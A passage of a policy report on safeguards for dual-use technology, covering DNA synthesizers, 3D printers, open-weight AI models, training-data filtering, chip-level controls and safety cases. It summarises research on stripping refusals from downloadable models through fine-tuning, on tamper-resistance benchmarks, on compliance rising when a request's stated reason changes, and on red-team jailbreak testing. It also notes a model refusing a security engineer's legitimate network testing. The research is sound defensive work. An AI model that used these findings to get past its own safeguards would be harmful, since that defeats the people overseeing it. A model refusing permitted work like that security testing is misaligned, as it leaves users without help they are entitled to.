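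Privacy is another objection. Opponents told the committee that printers are not powerful enough to check designs themselves, so the designs would have to go to a company's servers. EFF also expects manufacturers to sell the same restricted printers everywhere rather than make a separate version for California, and asks what else the blocking system might be used for later. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, security researcher Schneier compares the idea to copy protection, which tries to stop general-purpose computers from doing specific things. He sympathises with the goal but does not think the blocking will work.

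These criticisms are strong if the aim is to stop a skilled gunmaker, but weaker if it is to stop a teenager who downloads a well-known design and prints it. Gun safety advocates are partly concerned about children and others who cannot legally buy a gun, and even an imperfect block could stop some of them. But other laws may achieve more. The number of ghost guns recovered in California fell by 23% between 2021 and 2023, without any blocking in printers. In 2022 the state began regulating unfinished gun frames much like finished guns, which may have contributed to the fall.

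### Synthesizers compared with the three precedents

| Device and target | Easy to define? | Few manufacturers? | Does the owner gain by disabling the check? | Does one failure matter much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copiers: banknotes | Yes, issuers add a mark | Fairly few | Hardly ever | No |
| iPhones: known abuse images | Yes, but not new images | Only Apple | Yes, privacy | Yes, for a child or a wrongly accused owner |
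| 3D printers: gun parts | No | No | Yes, fewer refusals and more privacy | Yes, but there are other ways to get a gun |
| Synthesizers: dangerous DNA | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Possibly catastrophic |
| Local AI models: harmful requests | Rarely | Few leading developers, but anyone can alter a copy | Often | Yes, an altered copy can spread |

Dangerous DNA is harder to define than a banknote, because natural viruses have no watermark, but easier to define than a gun part. Screening tools already recognise most known dangerous sequences in tests, while gun detection does not yet have a performance standard.

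There are still few enough synthesizer makers for a government to negotiate with all of them, as the central banks did with copier makers, but that may not last. Legislators turned to 3D printers only after millions were in use, and neither state's law requires owners to modify the printers they already have. Requiring safeguards in synthesizers while few are in use would avoid much of this problem.

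Most laboratories do not want to make anything dangerous, but a researcher may still want to disable a check that keeps blocking harmless work. Accurate screening and quick exemptions therefore improve security as well as convenience.

Pathogens differ from counterfeit banknotes in how much damage a single failure to block them could cause. Counterfeiting causes damage through many fairly small crimes, so a block that stopped 90% of attempts would prevent most of the damage. With pathogens, nearly all the damage might come from one attempt, and the person making it is likely to be more skilled and determined than most. A synthesizer that stopped 90% of attempts might stop curious or careless users but not that person.

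Blocking alone is therefore not enough for synthesizers, and someone also needs to investigate suspicious requests. Reporting drew fierce objections when Apple proposed it, but a synthesizer handles only DNA sequences, usually in a workplace, rather than a person's messages and family photos. The objection to a secret list still applies, because a laboratory that uses encrypted screening cannot read the list, just as iPhone owners could not have read Apple's. A company might someday lobby to add its patented genes. Public rules for what belongs on the list, and outside audits of whether the operator follows them, would reduce this risk.

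### AI models on the user's own computer

A downloaded AI model is more like a 3D printer than a copier. Schneier's comparison with copy protection applies well to language models, because they are also general-purpose tools whose harmful uses are hard to define.

Only a few companies develop the leading open-weight models, but having few makers helps less here than with copiers, because anyone with suitable hardware can alter a model and publish the result. Advanced AI chips also come from only a few companies, which is one reason to consider putting limits in the chips instead.

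Honest users often have something to gain by removing a model's restrictions. A model may refuse to help a security engineer test their own company's network, for example, and the engineer would lose nothing by switching to a version without the restrictions.

Built-in refusals can still stop some casual misuse, since many people will run a model without modifying it. But this protection is less durable than a copier's, because once an expert has published an unrestricted version, casual users only need to download it.

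## Can safeguards be built into a model that anyone can download?

Developers can build in safeguards that make a downloadable model less useful for some kinds of harm, but nobody has found a way to make these safeguards permanent. Casper and colleagues write that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can realistically aim to make that work expensive and tedious. By this standard, leaving dangerous material out of the training data has clearly worked better than trying to fix the model afterwards.

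### Refusals and filters become optional

Users of a downloaded model can switch off its filters, and they can undo its refusal training through fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on selected data. Refusal training only teaches the model when to withhold knowledge and doesn't remove that knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

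*AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, a benchmark published in July 2026 by the London-based nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, shows how much difference this makes. The nonprofit tested 27 leading models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each prompt was a single question in English, with no follow-up. Four models were hosted and the rest were open-weight, including two that someone had modified to remove their refusals.

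Overall, the models fully refused 57% of requests. About a third of responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what they could easily find with a web search. The two altered models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

Anthropic's Claude, a hosted model, and Falcon3, an open-weight one, ranked safest. The test included only four hosted models, too few to show which kind generally refuses better, but an open-weight model can evidently refuse about as well as a hosted one until someone alters it. Many of the models were not very reliable even without alteration. Compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the testers changed only the stated reason for a request.

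The test covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse listed by Tech Against Terrorism, which considers the results a conservative minimum. But high compliance does not mean every answer was correct. A model that contains little information about a subject can't help much with it, even if it never refuses a request, so some researchers try to limit the information a model contains instead of the requests it answers.

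### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is extra training meant to remove knowledge of a subject from a finished model. One widely tested version scrambles the model's internal response to text about that subject while keeping its response to other text steady. The model then does badly on questions about the subject.

Safeguards built into a downloadable model rarely last. Casper and colleagues found that others could consistently undo them within dozens of steps of fine-tuning. A step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of examples. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more, but when other teams test these defences, even the most durable hold for only several hundred steps.

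Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. They took models that had unlearned medicine and models that had been trained on little medical text, then trained both on medical articles. The models that had unlearned medicine improved almost immediately, while the others improved more gradually. This suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

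### Training a model to resist later changes

Another approach is to train the model to resist tampering. The developer simulates changes an attacker might make and adjusts the weights so that those changes are less effective. But the developer can simulate only some kinds of tampering, and an attacker can try others.

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering test on 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences. For each model and test, they searched for the settings that did the most damage, as a serious attacker would. They counted only cases where the altered model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies with every request but can no longer reason poses little threat.

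All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most damaging change, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully a model helps with harmful requests. The best of the five defences lowered the worst score by 0.12. But it cut the model's general test score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before anyone had tampered with the model, and few people would choose to use such a model.

In their own tests, Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models, with similarly poor results. When they limited the attacker to a much weaker attempt, some carefully tuned defences did help. Such defences may therefore be worth having against accidents, since even harmless fine-tuning, such as a company might do to adapt a model to its own work, weakened refusals in these tests.

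Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In early tests, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter. The benchmark covered only models trained to refuse, not models that lack the dangerous knowledge.

### *Deep Ignorance*

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and AISI ran the most thorough public test of leaving that knowledge out. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models differed only in their safeguards and in what the developers removed from the training text.

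The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and flagged any document that contained at least two. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. A small AI classifier could then read the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. The whole process used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

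The stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had flagged, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weaker version used the classifier in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test on biology related to biological threats. The questions are fairly harmless and stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% by always choosing the longest of the four answers, when random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a harder version in which the model did not see the answers side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did about as well as chance.

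The filtered models did not noticeably lose unrelated abilities. They matched the ordinary model on general knowledge outside biology, reading comprehension and everyday reasoning.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text. This was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training had withstood. Training on unrelated encyclopedia articles had no effect on the filtered models' safeguard, although it quickly disabled the safeguards developers had added to finished models.

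### Is 10,000 steps enough?

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a training run of 10,000 steps costs about $50 in rented computing. O'Brien and colleagues accept that someone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage several thousand.

They think suitable data may be the real obstacle. The test they used and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would probably be harder to put together. This is plausible, but nobody has established how good the data has to be. The obstacle also disappears if someone publishes a suitable collection.

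Protein language models learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text, and researchers use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights. Some developers of biological AI models already leave viral data out of training, although that data is easy to get. Evo 2's training data excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants, and ESM3-open's excludes many viral proteins.

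Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. This filtering made the larger models noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses and hardly affected their performance on other tasks. But most viral sequences are public, and restoring the lost ability cost less than $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on who can get the models or the data. They also found that a model without data on a particular family of viruses did not readily work it out from other families, which is an encouraging sign for data controls.

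### When the missing information comes from outside

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models, which had done badly from memory, did well with the summaries.

This is a serious limit because many current models can search the web and read long documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could find the same material without the model, so the model may add little. But finding the right paper and seeing why it matters takes some expertise. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do. The same may be true of AI models, so a filtered model may still be a worse research assistant than an unfiltered one. As far as they know, nobody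 has tested this directly in large models.

One of the safeguards applied after training stopped the models from using the supplied summaries, so it was a useful addition to filtering. But no combination of safeguards worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject to the training data, hoping it would be harder to correct than a lack of knowledge. This had no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

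*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) added a more promising step to filtering the training data. At regular intervals during training, it used some of the removed documents to push the model away from the subject. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. With this step, a model with about 1 billion parameters needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. That was still only about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 to 20 books. The unfiltered model was also small and probably not very good at medicine, so there was little to catch up on.

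### What filtering costs legitimate biology

A keyword search that discards every flagged document will remove a lot of harmless biology. Even with a good classifier, some documents are hard to sort, because an article on farming may contain one paragraph about a pathogen.

Rathi and Radford therefore removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their classifier used the surrounding text to judge each token, since "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. They too chose medicine as the subject to remove, and they measured the damage to biology, the most closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing documents did. There was still a slight loss in biology, but none in more distant subjects.

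Glarou and Jaggi found the same pattern. In their largest model, filtering out whole documents increased errors by 1.27 on their scale for medical questions, 0.44 for biology questions and only 0.03 for general questions. Adding their suppression method raised these increases to 4.09, 0.59 and 0.16. Errors rose far more in medicine than in biology, so the method is fairly selective, but it would still reduce accuracy more for biologists than for people asking general questions.

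Filtering most hinders people who work on the filtered subject. A team designing a vaccine needs to know how mutations change a virus, and Maiwald and colleagues' filter made the model worse at predicting this, one of the abilities it reduced. The team could restore the ability cheaply by retraining the model on viral data, but an attacker with the same data could do so just as cheaply.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) suggest a way to serve both groups. They built a model with small extra modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Training on virology text always updated the virology module but only sometimes updated the main network, so much of the specialised knowledge ended up in the module. With a module switched off, the model performed about the same as if that subject had been filtered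 out of its training data.

A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The vaccine team would then have to use the model through an outside provider, which might be a problem if the team's work is confidential. The design is also still experimental, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

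### Who decides what to leave out?

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the methods used to filter dangerous biology out of training data can also be used to suppress other specific information. A keyword filter can remove mentions of a historical event, and a more advanced filter can remove a viewpoint. If the filtered data is public, other developers may train on it without knowing what is missing.

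This objection becomes stronger as the safeguards improve. At present, a user who notices a gap in a model's account of history can retrain the model fairly cheaply to fill it. A method that made retraining difficult would also make a censor's omissions harder to fix.

Developers could reduce the problem by publishing the subjects they exclude and their rules for excluding them, without releasing the dangerous documents. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how well it had worked.

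### Do results on small models carry over to large ones?

The models in these filtering experiments are very small by current standards. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models, which were also weaker than other models of their size.

The trends so far are mostly encouraging. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering out medical data hurt the larger models' ability to predict medical text more. With medical tokens removed, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the compute. Removing whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the compute. Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened up to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald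 and colleagues also saw it widen with size in protein models.

Roland and colleagues offer a likely explanation. A small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so its further progress depends more on specialised text, which filtering removes.

The evidence is less clear on whether filtering also becomes harder to undo as models grow. In the protein models, recovery became steadily harder with size. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, the amount of medical text needed to undo filtering alone fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, as the model grew about ninefold. Only the models with the added suppression became much more resistant as they grew.

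| Experiment | Subject left out | Largest model | Training used to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to biological threats | 6.9 billion parameters | Substantial resistance through about 300 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | 3 billion | Full recovery for $47 to $79 of computing |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering alone | Medicine | 1 billion | Full recovery after 0.1 million tokens |
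| Glarou and Jaggi, with suppression | Medicine | 1 billion | Full recovery after 2.1 million tokens |

These figures are not directly comparable because O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer exam questions, while the other two teams mainly measured how well a model predicted text or protein sequences.

Larger models cost more to retrain. If the cost rises in proportion, a model that uses 15 times as many parameters for each token as the *Deep Ignorance* models would need about $750 of computing for the same run, as well as bigger machines and more skill. These demands might put off a curious teenager but not an organised group.

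Larger models may also learn more from the dangerous text that a filter misses. Roland and colleagues tested a milder version of this problem by leaving half the training data unlabelled, so a filter could not recognise the sensitive documents in it. The filtered model learned the excluded subjects about as well as an ordinary model does with 85% of its training. The modular design reduced this to 60%, apparently because the modules absorbed some of the unlabelled material too.

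Casper and colleagues cite research that found one version of filtering ineffective on OpenAI's widely used gpt-oss model. They think success may depend on details that developers rarely publish. A developer would therefore be unwise to assume a filter has worked without trying to undo it before release.

### Why cyber skills are harder to leave out

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues contrast these facts with general tendencies, such as using abusive language or complying with harmful requests. Earlier attempts to filter out toxic text did not make models reliably safer, perhaps because a model can produce such text without special knowledge.

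Hacking depends partly on precise facts, such as the details of a known flaw in a program, and filtering the training data could remove some of these. But an attacker also needs to read unfamiliar code, find its errors and test ideas until one works, and a programmer fixing a crash needs the same skills. A model learns these skills from the ordinary code and technical discussion that make it useful for programming, so removing a small set of dangerous documents would not remove them.

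Roland and colleagues included cybersecurity among their removable subjects, with good results. But their cybersecurity material was research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted the text of those papers. The main network still learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model worse at predicting cybersecurity papers, which may have little effect on its ability to break into a computer. Roland and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to separate wanted and unwanted skills cleanly when they overlap heavily.

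Casper and colleagues likewise consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defence. Defenders need to find the same flaws as attackers, ideally before attackers do. A cyber model can also check its work by running code, so it may be able to make up for missing facts by experimenting, whereas a biology model would need a laboratory.

Removing a model's ability to hack might also make it bad at programming, and few people would download such a model. This matters because open-weight models are already only months behind the best hosted ones at cyberattacks.

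## Can computer chips enforce limits on what AI does locally?

AI chips could enforce limits on where they operate, how much computing they do and which software they run, but they cannot readily distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers designed most published proposals to stop chip smuggling or to let governments check on large training runs. These measures would do little to stop one person from misusing a downloaded model. Encrypting a model's weights so that the model runs only on approved chips is more promising, but it works only for models not released openly.

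All of these are hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into a chip or device that report on its use or limit it.

### Checking where a chip is

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the chips were easy to smuggle because nobody could tell where a chip was or who owned it after export.

Suppose a company in Singapore buys a rack of Nvidia chips. A trusted server nearby sends one of the chips a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server and cannot be in mainland China.

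This gives a rough area rather than an address, which is enough for export control. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses a similar method to track its own AI chips across its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

The main weakness is the private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that if someone extracted it, another chip could be passed off as the original. One remedy is to seal the chip and a secure processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure that would, for example, destroy the chip if anyone tried to extract the key. Developing the enclosure might take one to two years, and mass-producing it and fitting it to existing chips might take another year.

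A location check does not show what a chip is computing, so it cannot distinguish a programmer fixing a crash from a criminal attacking a hospital if both are using the same data centre.

### Checking which software it runs

Hardware attestation lets a chip prove what software it is running. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software, signs it with its private key and sends it to an outside party, who compares it with the fingerprints of approved programs. Some chips can also run the software in a trusted execution environment, an area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change.

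*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara et al., 2025) suggests that hardware could produce trustworthy measurements of a job, such as its size or running time, while preserving privacy. An inspector could then check, without seeing the model or its data, whether a training run had stayed below an agreed limit.

The fingerprint identifies the program but not the user's purpose, because the same software runs Kimi K3 whether someone asks it to repair a login system or break into one. However, attestation could prove that a particular filter is running alongside the model, and the filter could examine the request.

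Attestation is also further from use than location checks. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) ranks 20 mechanisms by feasibility. It rates location checks based on signal delays as likely to be possible soon, and lists attestation that regulators could rely on among the mechanisms that still need research.

### Licences and limits on large clusters

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes offline licensing, which disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. A data-centre operator would apply for licences, and the regulator would sign them if it approved the operator. Each chip would check the signature before working, and would need a new licence when the old one ran out. Petrie's aims were to prevent unregulated training of dangerous frontier models and to enforce export controls.

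The maker could deliver this design as an update to firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, so it might work on chips already in use. Petrie estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had three fairly common security features: a check that firmware is genuine, a block on returning to older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents without power. But the owner would have to install the update, and few owners would want one that lets a regulator switch off their chips.

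Another proposal is to limit how many chips can work together. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chip that could exchange data quickly only with a small, fixed group of others would be much less useful for such training but still good for smaller jobs. Chips could also count their own calculations so that a regulator would know when a job had passed a limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this counting and hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms that still need research.

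| Mechanism | Main purpose | What it can show or limit | Can it recognise a harmful request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | Export control | The chip's rough location | No |
| Attestation | Checking large training runs | Which software is running | No, but it can prove that a filter is running |
| Renewable licence | Export control and large training runs | Who may keep using the chip | No |
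| Cluster limit | Large training runs | How many chips work together | No |
| Encrypted weights | Protecting a model from theft and alteration | Which chips and software can run the model | Only through a filter in the approved software |

### Misuse takes far fewer chips than training

Petrie accepts that attackers might defeat the licensing system, but notes that this could require expensive equipment and be hard to do reliably on thousands of chips. That is reassuring about a secret training run, but much less so about local misuse, since running Kimi K3 takes only about eight data-centre chips. The retraining that might restore a small model's missing knowledge costs about $50, and a job that small is far below what a cluster limit could prevent.

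Many models don't need data-centre chips, since a gaming card can run models roughly as good as the best from about a year earlier. A draft of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, explicitly excluded consumer hardware and edge devices, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Extending chip controls to gaming cards would affect millions of harmless owners, and the cards they already have would probably keep working without the new controls.

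Licences could still help a little with the largest open-weight models. A regulator would know who operates the chips, and could refuse to renew the licence of a cloud company that ignored clear evidence of abuse. But the company would have to find that evidence itself, because its chips would not provide it.

### Encrypted weights

The case for hardware controls is stronger for models that developers have not yet released. A developer could encrypt a model before distributing it and give the key only to approved chips. The developer would then keep some control over the model without having to host it.

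Suppose a vaccine company wants a model with full knowledge of virology but will not send its research to an outside server. The developer sends the company an encrypted copy of the model. The company's chips use attestation to prove that they are genuine and running approved software. The developer then sends the key straight to a sealed-off area of the chips, where the software decrypts the weights and runs the model. The company's questions stay in its own building, and its staff never have a readable copy of the weights.

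If the key expired regularly, the developer would regain several of a provider's powers. It would know which organisation had the model, and could cut off a customer or retire a faulty version by refusing to renew the key. The approved software could prevent fine-tuning and include a filter that users could not switch off. The chip itself still couldn't interpret text, but it would guarantee that the filter was running.

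That filter would make mistakes, as filters on hosted models do. If it reported nothing to the developer, nobody would follow up on refusals, which is also true of on-device screening in offline synthesizers. Reporting only refusals would be a reasonable compromise, although some customers would object even to that.

Encryption would also remove much of what people value in open weights. Users could keep their data private, but they could no longer alter the model freely or rely on having it permanently. Developers would have to choose this method before release, because no chip can encrypt the copies of K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

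The most serious risk is that someone extracts the weights. Breaking the licence on one chip unlocks only that chip, but breaking the encryption once could produce a file that anyone can copy. A hosted model's weights can leak too, but its provider physically secures the servers. When encrypted weights run on local hardware, the attacker may own the machine and have months to work on it. Encrypted weights therefore seem better suited to vetted customers with confidential work than to the general public.

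### Prototypes and Nvidia's position

Location checks are the closest to deployment. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, reports that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100 chips. Technology trade associations argue that the method needs testing on a global scale before the law requires it. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22 because the associations also oppose the deployment that would provide such a test. That objection is fair, but working prototypes don't show that the method will withstand determined smugglers.

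In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

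On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can track chips for US government audits. The rule applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

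### The Chip Security Act

Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025). By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed it and two related bills on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to add the three bills to the defence package.

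The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Department of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help reveal whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. Commerce could accept periodic on-site audits instead of location signals, so the mechanism need not be part of the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that audits would suit data centres that stay offline.

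Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could be predictable and give owners time to prepare. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants random or short-notice visits like those in nuclear inspections. The suggestion is sensible, and Commerce could probably adopt it without a change to the bill.

The Act would do almost nothing about local misuse. It covers exported chips, so an American could buy the same chip in the US without any tracking. The draft that CSIS analysed also did not require kill switches, and it postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down, until after a feasibility study.

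The two related bills also concern China. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months and address Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment.

In 2025 Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without the proper export licence. Foster now intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced AI chip, with a check before the chip could connect. If the 2027 bill also covered chips in the United States, it would be much closer to Petrie's proposal than the Chip Security Act is.

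### Who controls the switch?

A location check that shows only which country a chip is in threatens privacy very little. Attestation could reveal much more, such as which programs a company runs, and a government might use this to find software it dislikes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats preventing "unnecessarily-broad surveillance" as an unsolved research problem.

Security functions can create flaws of their own. Someone who stole a regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips, and someone who disrupted renewals could shut down computers that a hospital depends on. The draft that CSIS analysed prohibited features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process. It also required Commerce to make sure the mandatory mechanisms did not introduce exploitable flaws. That is a good rule, but no official can guarantee that a complicated chip has no flaws.

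Licensing would also give a regulator power over everyone who needs the chips. Petrie suggested spreading this power by requiring signatures from several regulators, much as SecureDNA splits its key among several keyservers. This would help less if all the regulators answered to the same government.

Other countries may not accept American control over hardware they have bought. In July 2026, the Chinese embassy said that arbitrary disruption of supply chains "serves no one's interest" (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an interest in opposing the bills, but friendly countries might also hesitate to run hospitals or banks on chips that the US government could switch off. Stricter controls would give countries more reason to buy chips elsewhere.

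### Would the same mechanisms work in a DNA synthesizer?

Hardware limits would probably work better on DNA synthesizers than on AI chips, because a synthesizer performs one narrow task. Its security processor can check that the sequence about to be made matches the one a screener approved, whereas an AI chip has no comparable way to check what a user intends.

Srimokla and Petrie argue in *Towards Hardware-Governed Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2026) that the mechanisms for AI chips transfer almost directly to DNA synthesizers. Petrie adapts earlier work, including the licensing design and a separate design in which a secure processor next to an AI chip checks whether each job follows agreed rules.

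The proposed synthesizer would have a similar security computer, called a guarantee processor. When a researcher enters a sequence, the processor gets signed evidence that the sequence passed screening, either from an outside service or from software on the machine. It sends a regulator this evidence, the machine's identity, and a random number that prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. The regulator may also check the researcher's identity or the machine's location before signing the approval. The processor then checks that the sequence about to be made matches the approved one, and stops the job if it does not.

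Each approval also gives the regulator a signed record that doesn't store the sequence in readable form but could help investigators trace misused DNA. A laboratory without a network connection could store a few approvals in advance, each valid for one sequence until an expiry date. Later expiry dates would be more convenient, but they would also keep a stolen machine usable for longer.

This is a form of remote authorisation, which US policy will soon require for new machines sold to federally funded laboratories. Chip research mainly contributes a way to enforce this authorisation. The processor must reject altered firmware and prevent a return to an older version, as in Petrie's licensing design. Srimokla and Petrie acknowledge that if these protections fail, so does the approval system.

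Unlike an AI chip's output, a synthesizer's product depends on chemicals and moving parts as well as software, so someone with access to the inside might interfere with the physical process after an honest approval. Srimokla and Petrie propose sealed cartridges that can be verified as genuine, sensors that compare the process with the approved plan, and a case that shows when someone has opened it. This part of the design is new, and they consider it the hardest.

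The paper describes the design as preliminary and reports no working machine. The design is meant to stop skilled hobbyists and small teams with access to a workshop, not a well-funded government. The extra sensors and sealed parts would make a machine more expensive and harder to repair independently. The design also cannot stop someone from building an unregulated synthesizer, so it will help only if buying a regulated machine remains the easiest option.

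## What can a safety case claim when nobody can monitor use?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still argue that the release is acceptably safe, but the argument has to hold for the most dangerous version anyone could make from those weights. The usual argument for a hosted model is that its provider can slow attackers down, ban them and fix weaknesses in time. None of these measures work on a downloaded copy, so the developer has to show instead that the model lacks dangerous abilities even after hostile retraining, that it adds little to what people can already get, or that barriers outside the model will stop an attacker.

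### Claims, arguments and evidence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard. Under that definition, a safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, and it applies only to a given use in a given environment.

A safety case for a lift, for example, might claim that the lift can safely carry eight people. That claim depends on narrower ones, such as that the cable can hold the weight and that the brakes will stop the car if the cable snaps. A load test supports the first of these, and a brake test supports the second. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look for the claim with the weakest support. The safety case covers only carrying people, so it no longer applies if the owner starts using the lift to move pianos.

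For AI misuse, the DeepMind paper describes two kinds of case. In an inability case, the developer uses tests to show that the model cannot give much dangerous help. If the model can give such help, the developer needs a case based on safeguards that stop people from using that ability. Both kinds are a problem for open weights because the developer doesn't know the environment the model will run in, including who will run it, with what tools and after what changes.

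### A safety case for a hosted model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer whose hosted assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer's main claim is that safeguards keep the assistant's expected harm below a set threshold.

The assistant refuses harmful requests, and classifiers check both questions and answers. The developer verifies customers' identities, suspends and then bans people who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. It also pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates the assistant and classifiers every 24 hours.

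To measure how much these safeguards slow an attacker down, the developer hires a red team to try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Banning red-team members would interrupt the test, so each time the developer would have banned someone, it instead adds the time a banned user would need to get back in, as estimated in a separate test.

The developer then converts the delay into an estimate of risk:

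risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success. It combines *p(t)*, the chance of success after working for time *t*, with *f(t)*, which describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant to get the risk the assistant adds.

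Suppose a novice needs 200 answers and can use 10 a day. With an unprotected assistant, this takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards adds 60 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and many people would give up before then.

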